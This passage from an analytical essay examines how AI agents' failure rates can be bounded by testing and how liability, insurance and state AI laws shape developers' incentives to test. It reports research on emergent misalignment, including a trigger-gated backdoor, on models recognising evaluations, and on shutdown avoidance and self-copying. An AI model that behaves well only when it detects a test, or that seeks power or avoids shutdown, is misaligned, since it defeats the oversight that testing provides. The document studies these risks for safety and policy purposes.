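Reported injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare their rate with that of human drivers. By the 2016 calculation, 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement over the human rate of reported injuries, and Waymo's reported improvement is far larger than that. Ten years of progress have therefore produced much stronger evidence about ordinary injuries than about deaths.

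The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out, quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Waymo pools miles from many software releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for each. To decide whether a new release is ready, it relies on other evidence, including simulations. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a study needs no new miles, but it can only cover kinds of crash that people have already had.

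### How many trials agent B needs

Trials of a software agent can run side by side on rented computers, so the obstacle is usually cost, not time. B's developer also has an advantage over the car companies, because it knows that B's true rate is either 1 or 19 failures per million. It needs enough trials to have a good chance of seeing the bad version fail. For a 95% chance, the number is

3 ÷ (19 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 158,000 trials.

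The good version has about a 15% chance of failing at least once in the same trials, which would be a false alarm.

Suppose, as before, that the developer buys the $1.2 million safeguard if it sees any failure. If B is the good version, the total expected cost is $262,000, which includes sometimes buying the safeguard unnecessarily. If B is the bad version, it is $1,415,000. The average is about $839,000, compared with $1 million if the developer runs no test, so the trial is worth about $161,000. At 50 cents a task, the trial costs $79,000. Reasonable care would therefore require a test of this kind.

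It wouldn't necessarily require this one. The 100,000-task trial considered earlier is worth about $164,000 and would cost only $50,000. Extending it to 158,000 tasks would catch the bad version more often, but it would also produce more false alarms, each of which would waste over a million dollars. Ninety-five per cent is a statistical convention, and there is no reason to expect it to give the most economical number of trials.

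The longer trial becomes more useful if the developer doesn't react to a single failure. The chance of exactly one failure in 158,000 tasks is about 13% for the good version and 15% for the bad one, so one failure is almost no evidence of which version B is. If the developer waits for a second failure before buying the safeguard, false alarms fall to about 1%. It will miss the bad version about 20% of the time, but the trial is now worth about $198,000. A jury that learned of one failure in testing might well assume the developer had ignored a warning, even though carrying on was the right decision here.

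If none of the 158,000 trials fails, the chance that B is the bad version falls from 50% to about 5%, and its average failure rate falls to about 2 per million. The zero-failure bound from the same trials is 19 per million. The difference is entirely due to the developer knowing beforehand that B had one of two failure rates, and few real developers know this about their systems.

Random trials are a slow way to find a fault that occurs only in particular circumstances. Suppose B fails only on tasks that involve a certain customs form, which turns up once in 10,000 tasks. The bad version gets 19% of these tasks wrong and the good version 1%, which gives the same overall rates as before. Testers would have to suspect the form first, but then 15 trials with it would cost $7.50 and have a 96% chance of exposing the bad version.

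### Forecasting from near misses

A model can pass a test narrowly. Asked for dangerous instructions, it may refuse 999 times and comply once, and a test that samples one answer will probably record a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to use this hidden variation. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a particular harmful output. The method then works as follows:

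1. Collect a few hundred or a thousand queries of the kind that people will send after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one, by sampling many answers or by reading from the model how probable it makes a specific harmful answer.
3. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −log(−log p).
4. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a query is (one in 100, one in 1,000) and fit a straight line.
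5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. −log p then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, that factor is one half.

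| Riskiest query in | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 queries | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 queries | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 queries | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 queries | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But based on the measured probabilities, at least one of the first million users is likely to send a query that causes a failure about a third of the time.

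The researchers forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers every query once.

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ widely. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is one in a million and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer, is 63%.

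To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent multiple in brackets.

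| Forecast | Extreme-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (50 times) | 2.4 (250 times) |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 (6 times) | 4.04 (11,000 times) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 (20 times) | 2.5 (320 times) |

The new method is clearly better than the baseline and makes fewer of the dangerous mistakes, which are underestimates. It underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. It also did well in a separate experiment on whether assistants with different instructions would choose to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. But that experiment used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

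An average error of 20 times is still large, about the size of the gap between the good and bad versions of B, so a developer often couldn't tell from such a forecast which version it had. Aggregate risk is also only the chance of at least one harmful output, while the Hand formula uses expected harm, which depends on how many harmful outputs there will be and how much damage each does.

The method may matter more for foreseeability. A developer whose 1,000 test queries produced no failures could argue that it had no warning. That argument is much weaker if the underlying probabilities of failure were rising steeply and a published method would have shown it.

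The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but going from 1,000 queries to the billions a popular model may answer each day takes at least six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked it that far out. The method also can't forecast a kind of harm that nobody thought to test for, because someone has to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas.

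### When use differs from the tests

Both the zero-failure bound and the forecasts assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. A small departure from this can swamp the result. Suppose a share s of real tasks is unlike anything in the tests. The tests reveal nothing about those tasks, so in the worst case all of them fail, and the limit on the overall failure rate becomes

(1 − s) × 3/n + s.

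After 158,000 trials without a failure, the first part is about 19 per million. If one task in 1,000 is of an untested kind, the second part adds 1,000 per million. More trials of the kind already tested would barely reduce the total, so the developer would do better to test the untested kind or stop the agent from accepting it.

Failures may not be independent either. Suppose one agent prepares payments and another checks them, and each misses one error in 1,000. If their mistakes were unrelated, one error in a million would get past both. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the checker misses every error the first agent misses, one error in 1,000 gets past both, and a developer who multiplied the two rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

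Updates can make testing much more expensive. According to the same survey, a change to the model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate earlier evidence, so the developer has to retest whatever the change affects. If B's developer released a new version every two weeks, a million tasks spread over a year would involve 26 versions. Running the 158,000-task trial on each would cost about $2 million, twice the expected harm from never testing B. Frequent updates can therefore make full testing uneconomic even when one test of a stable version would clearly be worth it. A developer could reduce the cost by updating less often or, if it can identify what has changed, by testing only that.

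With learned systems, developers often can't estimate failures that tests haven't shown. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at one job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, sometimes recommending that AI enslave people. The original model gave no malicious answers to those questions. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class.

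A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records therefore can't assume that the original developer's test results still apply, even to subjects the records don't cover. Ordinary testing might not reveal the change. In one version of the experiment, the model gave malicious answers only when the request contained a particular trigger, so tests without the trigger would not have revealed the problem, however many were run. Researchers at OpenAI later reversed a similar effect with a few hundred harmless examples, which suggests that the repair can require little data once someone has noticed the problem.

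### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software deliberately written to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A language model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes many descriptions of tests and its training may reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the two models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. This makes good test results weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse outside tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves as well as it can in those. Only 15,800 of 158,000 clean trials then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour,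 so the zero-failure bound rises from 19 failures per million to 190. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound.

A developer rarely knows what share of tests its model recognises, so it can't simply correct for this. It can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real tasks, and it can keep monitoring the model after release. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live queries, where a developer could use rising elicitation probabilities to anticipate a failure. Using real queries also reduces the problem of unrepresentative tests. But users are already exposed to the danger while the developer collects this evidence.

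### The argument over sudden abilities

A few years ago, many researchers thought that larger models might gain new abilities without warning. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, developers could learn little about the next model by testing the current one.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. When its accuracy on each step is 50%, it solves about 0.1% of the problems. At 80% it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly if only finished answers are scored, but scoring each step would show the improvement earlier. Elicitation probabilities work in much the same way,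 by replacing a yes-or-no result with a number that changes gradually.

This explanation has held up for many tasks but not all. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some abilities that appeared only after a model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level, even under smoother scoring. So a developer that measures the right thing can often tell when a model is close to gaining a particular ability, and it has little excuse for relying on all-or-nothing scores for dangerous abilities. But nobody can reliably list in advance every ability the next model will have.

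### What the numbers can limit

Variation between runs is the easiest kind of unpredictability to bound. If an agent fails at random on tasks like those in the tests, enough trials will put an upper bound on its failure rate, even though nobody can predict which task will go wrong. Trials can also bound the rate of failures that follow an undiscovered pattern, as long as the circumstances that cause them come up about as often in the trials as in real use. If the agent changes between versions, each version's failure rate has to be bounded separately.

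The usefulness of a bound on unforeseen kinds of failure depends on how much damage they could do. After 3,000 clean and representative tests, a failure that would ruin $100,000 worth of goods has an expected cost of at most $100 per task. For a failure that would do $1 billion of damage, the limit is $1 million per task, and lowering it to $1 would take 3 billion clean tests. No laboratory can run that many realistic trials of an agent on a power grid, and the results would still mean little if the agent could tell it was being tested.

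The developer can sometimes limit the size of the loss instead. An agent that can spend only from an account holding $500, and has no other way to cause harm, can't lose more than $500, however strangely it behaves. The developer can set this limit without estimating the agent's failure rate, although someone has to test that the restriction on spending works.

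## Writing a measured standard, and its effect on the incentive to test

Safety engineers limit both the damage a failure can do and how often it may happen. The worse the damage, the rarer the failure has to be. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI agents, but it would have to decide what to do when nobody knows the failure rate, and it would need developers to want to measure it.

### Limits set by severity

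Aviation has the best-known limits on failure rates. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, gives a tolerable average rate for each class of failure.

| Class of failure | Possible effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
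| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators worked out the last figure from old accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators divided that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left one per billion hours for each.

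By the zero-failure bound, showing such a low rate through testing alone would take 3 billion hours of flying without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers instead combine parts whose failure rates they can measure. The FAA also tells them to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely, and to design the aircraft so that the failure isn't catastrophic.

The international standard IEC 61508 has a similar scale for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. The more a system has to reduce a risk, the higher its "safety integrity level". According to The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a level 1 system may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. At level 4, the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues describe level 4 as below 1 in 100,000, which is stricter than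 the standard. For systems that run continuously, Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives upper limits of one failure per 100,000 hours at level 1 and one per 100 million hours at level 4.

These calculations can change a lot when engineers account for what their tests miss. In an example from the 61508 Association, a pressure-protection system with three sensors and two valves fails once in 777 emergencies by the first calculation. After the engineers allow for more shared faults and for annual checks that miss some problems, such as a leak inside a valve, the figure becomes once in 295.

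The calculations in IEC 61508 cover random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. A fault in a trained model is more like a design fault, because every copy has it from the start. The standard deals with design faults mainly by prescribing how engineers must work, so a legislature couldn't simply assign an AI agent a safety integrity level and adopt the failure target for that level.

### AI laws based on use, model size and revenue

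The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more strictly when they are used in listed areas, such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. It requires these "high-risk" systems to perform consistently, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate. General-purpose models face extra duties if they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

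California, New York and Illinois use a higher threshold and also consider the developer's size. New York adopted California's definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The heaviest duties in both states fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois closely follows these definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

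| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Annual, from 1 January 2028 |

Large developers must also publish a safety framework in all three states. In New York, the Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

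None of these thresholds depends on how well the developer understands its model. If A and B came from companies of the same size and took the same computing power to train, they would face the same duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement that developers should take due care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. This statement appears in the legislature's statement of intent, and it concerns the size of the risk rather than how uncertain it is.

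### Rules that respond to uncertainty

Some safety rules become stricter when people know less. The FAA expects more extensive analysis of complex systems, which it defines as those whose operation or failures are hard to understand without analytical methods. It accepts that some of these systems can't be tested exhaustively, and lets manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined process of writing and checking requirements. That process would help little with a learned system, because nobody writes out its behaviour as requirements that an inspector could check.

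The FAA also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A manufacturer that doesn't know whether its main computer and its backup share a fault can't multiply their failure rates to get a lower combined rate.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, bars companies from claiming a dangerous failure rate below one per billion hours for a safety system in continuous or frequent use, even if their calculations give a lower rate.

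The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) comes closest to a rule about ignorance for AI. Companies that sign it decide in advance how much large-scale risk they will accept, and must include a safety margin when they judge whether a model is within that limit. The margin must allow for capabilities that evaluations miss, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and each company sets its own limits, so two developers with identical evidence could reach opposite decisions and both comply.

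In the US, a medical device manufacturer can submit a plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that describes future updates to its AI software, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time. A significant change outside the plan still needs the FDA's approval. A similar rule could reduce the cost of retesting an agent that changes every two weeks, but only if the developer can predict which behaviour an update might affect. That can be hard, because narrow training has been found to change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

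### An illustrative graded rule

The following rule combines these ideas. It is an original illustration, and no legislature has proposed it.

1. The developer states the largest loss that one failure could cause. That loss sets the tolerable failure rate.
2. The developer estimates the agent's failure rate. The upper end of a 95% range, not the middle, must be no higher than the tolerable rate.
3. A developer that can't show this may release the agent only in stages. It must monitor the agent, stop it after a failure and pay for the damage.

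Suppose legislators will tolerate an expected loss of $1.50 per task and that a test costs 50 cents.

| Largest loss from one failure | Tolerable failures per million tasks | Tests needed if none fails | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | 15 | 200,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 million | 0.15 | 20 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | 0.0015 | 2 billion | $1 billion |

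In each successive row, the loss is 100 times larger and the tolerable rate is 100 times lower, much as the FAA's limits fall by a factor of 100 from one class to the next. The table covers only property damage. Legislators would need separate limits for deaths and injuries, partly because of Keating's objection to trading lives against small savings.

The limit for $100,000 losses is 15 failures per million tasks. Agent A passes because its developer knows that it fails 10 times per million. Agent B's average is also 10, but its rate could be 19, so it doesn't pass yet.

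B's developer could run 200,000 tests. The good version would pass them all about 82% of the time, and the bad version about 2% of the time. The developer could instead buy the $1.2 million safeguard without testing, which would cut the worst possible rate from 19 to 1.9.

The rule doesn't penalise every kind of uncertainty. If B's rate were either 7 or 13, the developer wouldn't have to test it, because both rates are below 15. Testing it would also be worthless under the Hand formula.

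For the real B, the Hand formula also supports testing. A trial of 200,000 tasks costs $100,000 and is worth about $149,000 if the developer buys the safeguard after any failure. The Hand formula and the graded rule disagree when testing costs more than about 75 cents per task, because the trial then costs more than it is worth. In that case, someone who thinks care should follow expected harm would let B's developer skip the trial and release the agent. The graded rule would still require the trial, the safeguard or a staged release.

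A staged release may be the cheapest of these. If the developer stopped at the first failure, B would ruin about $58,000 worth of goods on average over its first 200,000 tasks, which is less than the tests would cost. The owners would bear that loss unless the rule made the developer pay. Payment can adequately compensate for ruined goods but not for a patient's death, so a staged release of a medical agent would also need either informed volunteers or a doctor's approval of each decision.

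Ordinary testing can't show that a system meets the limit in the bottom row of the table, and a staged release wouldn't help when the first failure could do $1 billion of damage. The developer would have to reduce the possible loss or add an independent barrier. Suppose an agent on a power grid gives a disastrous instruction once in 30,000 tasks, and a separate limiter misses one such instruction in 30,000. If those failures are unrelated, a disaster gets through about once in 900 million tasks, which is within the limit. Showing each rate would take 90,000 tests without a failure, or 180,000 in total instead of 2 billion. Under the FAA's approach, a second copy of the same model wouldn't count as a separate barrier, since it might make the same mistake.

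### Gaming the rule

A developer could lower its agent's reported failure rate without improving the agent by changing what counts as a task. If it counted each job as ten tasks, 10 failures per million jobs would become 1 per million tasks. The rule would need a fixed unit for each kind of work, such as a completed delivery or a patient treated.

Repeated testing is harder to spot. B's bad version has a 2% chance of passing one trial, but the chance would be about 20% if the developer could try ten times and report the best result. To prevent this, a regulator could require developers to register each trial before it starts and report every result. Secret test tasks would also help, because developers couldn't train their agents on them.

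The maximum loss a developer states needs the most careful checking, because a lower figure means fewer tests. A developer that said its agent could lose at most $1,000 would need only 2,000 clean tests, compared with 200,000 for $100,000. The developer should have to prove that limit, and a spending account that holds only $1,000 isn't enough proof if the agent can also send emails or change records.

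Developers could game rules based on computing power in a different way. A developer could stop training just below 10²⁶ operations and avoid the state laws' duties, although the model might be as capable as one just above the threshold.

### The burden on small developers

A trial of 200,000 tasks costs a two-person company as much as it costs a leading laboratory, but the small company may have fewer customers. If its agent will perform only 10,000 tasks, the expected loss even at B's worst rate is $19,000, and a $100,000 trial would be wasteful.

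The state laws deal with this by placing their heaviest duties on large developers. That protects start-ups, but a person whose goods are ruined loses just as much when a start-up is responsible. The staged option in the illustrative rule suits the problem better because its duties depend on how much the system is used. The small company could begin with a few thousand tasks, pay for any damage and count a clean record as part of the evidence. It would need insurance or other proof that it could pay.

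Small companies often build on another developer's model. They could rely on that developer's test results where the use is similar, but they would still have to test whatever they changed.

### When not knowing is cheaper

All of this assumes that developers want to know their failure rates. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason not to test. Test results can show that the model caused an injury. They can also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. A company that finds a worrying result therefore has a motive not to investigate further or tell anyone.

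The earlier comparison assumed that victims always win. Testing B and adding the safeguard if needed then cost $700,000 on average, and skipping the test cost $950,000. Since victims don't always win, testing is cheaper only if victims of an untested bad version would recover more than about 74% of their losses.

The test report can raise that figure. Even with the safeguard, the bad version would ruin about $190,000 of goods. Suppose a jury has a 10% chance of misreading the report as proof of recklessness and awarding ten times the loss. That adds $95,000 to the average cost of testing, and victims would then have to recover about 84% of their losses before testing became cheaper.

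Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still bring punitive damages. They would also still have to prove that the model caused their injury. Suppose a company can either sell access to a model through its own servers, which keep logs, or publish the model's weights. If it publishes the weights, a hacker's victims will find it harder to prove which model the hacker used, so the company has a reason to choose publication, the riskier option. Under negligence, a court might hold that choice against the company, but strict liability would not provide that deterrent.

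This argument rests on economic reasoning and on experience with other products, particularly toxic chemicals. It doesn't show how much less AI developers test. Testing also helps them in court. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, which said that the company had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Developers may therefore have an incentive to run tests that a model is likely to pass and avoid those that might reveal something new.

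Manufacturers of other dangerous products have the same motive, but many answer to a regulator that can require them to test anyway. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency can order companies to test chemicals. Ramakrishnan points out that AI developers have had no comparable regulator.

### The FTC's power to demand records

Government investigators can also demand to see what a company knows about its own systems. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, can order a company to hand over documents and order its executives to testify.

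These powers would let the FTC compare an AI company's public statements about safety with its private records. Investigators would have more to compare at a company that records many incidents and publishes detailed commitments than at one that keeps few records and promises little. If the FTC punishes only the companies that keep thorough records, other companies will learn to keep less thorough ones.

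Testimony reduces this advantage, because executives may have to explain what they knew even if nobody wrote it down. Investigators could also ask why a company with millions of users has so few incident reports. But if the company never ran a test, there are no results for them to find.

### Penalties for leaving a system untested

The illustrative rule treats an untested system as unpredictable. A developer with no evidence has no upper bound, so it can't make a full release and loses sales immediately, whether or not anyone ever sues. The rule's weakness is that the regulator must check the evidence before release, which takes staff and expertise.

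Courts could apply a similar idea afterwards. Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would increase what a developer owes once a victim has won a case:

- extra damages if the developer hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm
- extra damages if it hadn't employed independent experts to investigate such risks regularly
- personal liability for directors and officers if it hadn't employed such experts and a catastrophe followed
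- extra damages or personal liability if it had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe

Doubling the damages for an untested agent would cut the 74% figure for B to about 37%. That is a large improvement, but these penalties still apply only if a victim discovers the harm and wins in court. They also have little effect on a company already close to bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan warns that such a company may even "gamble for resurrection", taking more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive the lawsuits.

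Judges could infer causation even when nobody knows what a skipped test would have shown. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital prescribed too high a dose of a drug, and the patient developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could prove that the excess had caused it. The Second Circuit held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Applied to AI, this rule would make it riskier for developers to skip a test, though some would pay for harm that the test wouldn't have prevented.

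### Protected reports

Another approach is to reduce the risk that what a company knows will be used against it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the FAA generally doesn't impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. AI developers could report escapes from tests to a similar body, which would warn other laboratories without naming the source.

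Deciding how much to protect is difficult. If the law keeps the underlying test records out of court, victims lose the evidence they need. If it protects only the report, a victim's lawyer can still demand the records, and the company still has a reason not to create them. Pilots also have less to lose than a company facing billions of dollars in claims.

The state laws require reports instead of rewarding them. Under Illinois's law, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a short deadline is of little use without a duty to monitor. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that Illinois strengthened the rules on internal reporting by whistleblowers.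 Employees can therefore raise a danger that managers would prefer to ignore, but only if someone has found it.

### Outside audits

An independent auditor has less reason than a developer to avoid bad news. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audits with earlier laws that rely on developers' own documents and reports. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audits a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

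However, the auditor checks whether the developer follows a safety framework that the developer wrote, and a vague framework is easy to follow. An auditor might confirm that B's developer ran every test it had promised, even though none of those tests could distinguish 1 failure per million from 19. The illustrative rule would give the auditor a number to check.

The developer also hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Many people qualified to do audits have the ties to leading laboratories that Ramakrishnan describes. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. Even then, a victim's lawyer might obtain a critical audit report, so a company worried about lawsuits would still prefer the narrowest audit the law allows.

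### Compliance as a defence

Legislators could give developers a strong reason to test by promising that those who meet a testing standard won't be liable for negligence. Without such a promise, compliance offers much less protection. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed a fairly small set of reported American decisions about railways, cars, medical devices and other technologies. Courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive, and they rarely treated a breach as enough by itself to prove liability.

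A company's safety policy can be used as evidence against it. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a truck without a working back-up alarm reversed over a police officer and killed him. The company's policy required the alarm, although the law didn't. Massachusetts's highest court accepted the violation of the policy as evidence of negligence and upheld the company's conviction for homicide. This risk might lead an AI developer to promise less in its policy. Having no policy is also risky, because courts treat following a sound policy as evidence of care.

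The EU's AI Act has a partial compliance defence. Hurwitz and Lu explain that a system meeting an official European standard is presumed to satisfy the parts of the Act the standard covers. This presumption protects the developer from regulators but not from an injured person who sues under the new product liability directive.

Some American states have gone further. Michigan once protected drug makers from most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs. Its highest court upheld the law in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), but the legislature repealed it in 2023. Texas has a weaker version, which presumes that a company that complied wasn't at fault but lets the victim prove otherwise. The plaintiffs in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) overcame that presumption.

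A full defence would be particularly risky for AI. Hurwitz and Lu note that AI standards are appearing before engineers have much experience of accidents. If legislators approved a standard in 2027, a developer could use it in 2029 as a defence for harm from a danger that nobody knew about when it was written. The presumption is safer, especially if it lapses when the developer learns of a failure that the standard's tests didn't cover.

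### Insurance that rewards testing

Insurance can discourage testing regardless of how test results are used as evidence in court. Suppose a start-up with $1.6 million is strictly liable for B's failures. If it doesn't test, it can insure against the average loss for $1 million and keep $600,000 for certain. If it runs a free and perfect test, half the time it learns that B is the good version, pays $100,000 for insurance and keeps $1.5 million. The other half of the time, it spends $1.39 million on the safeguard and insurance and keeps $210,000. Testing leaves it with $855,000 on average, but a cautious founder might still prefer the certain $600,000. This is mainly a problem for small developers, because the gamble matters much less to a company with billions of dollars.

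Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe an insurance policy that removes the financial risk of testing. Every developer that agrees to test pays the same premium, and the insurer refunds the cost of extra safety measures if the test shows they are needed. For B, the premium would be $745,000, which covers the remaining losses and half the cost of a safeguard on average. The start-up would keep $855,000 whatever the test showed, so it would have no financial reason to avoid testing.

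The policy works only if the insurer can confirm that the developer tested the agent and installed the safeguard. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also assume that courts make no mistakes. Neither assumption is safe for AI yet, because insurers have little experience with the technology and there is no agreement on which tests are good enough.
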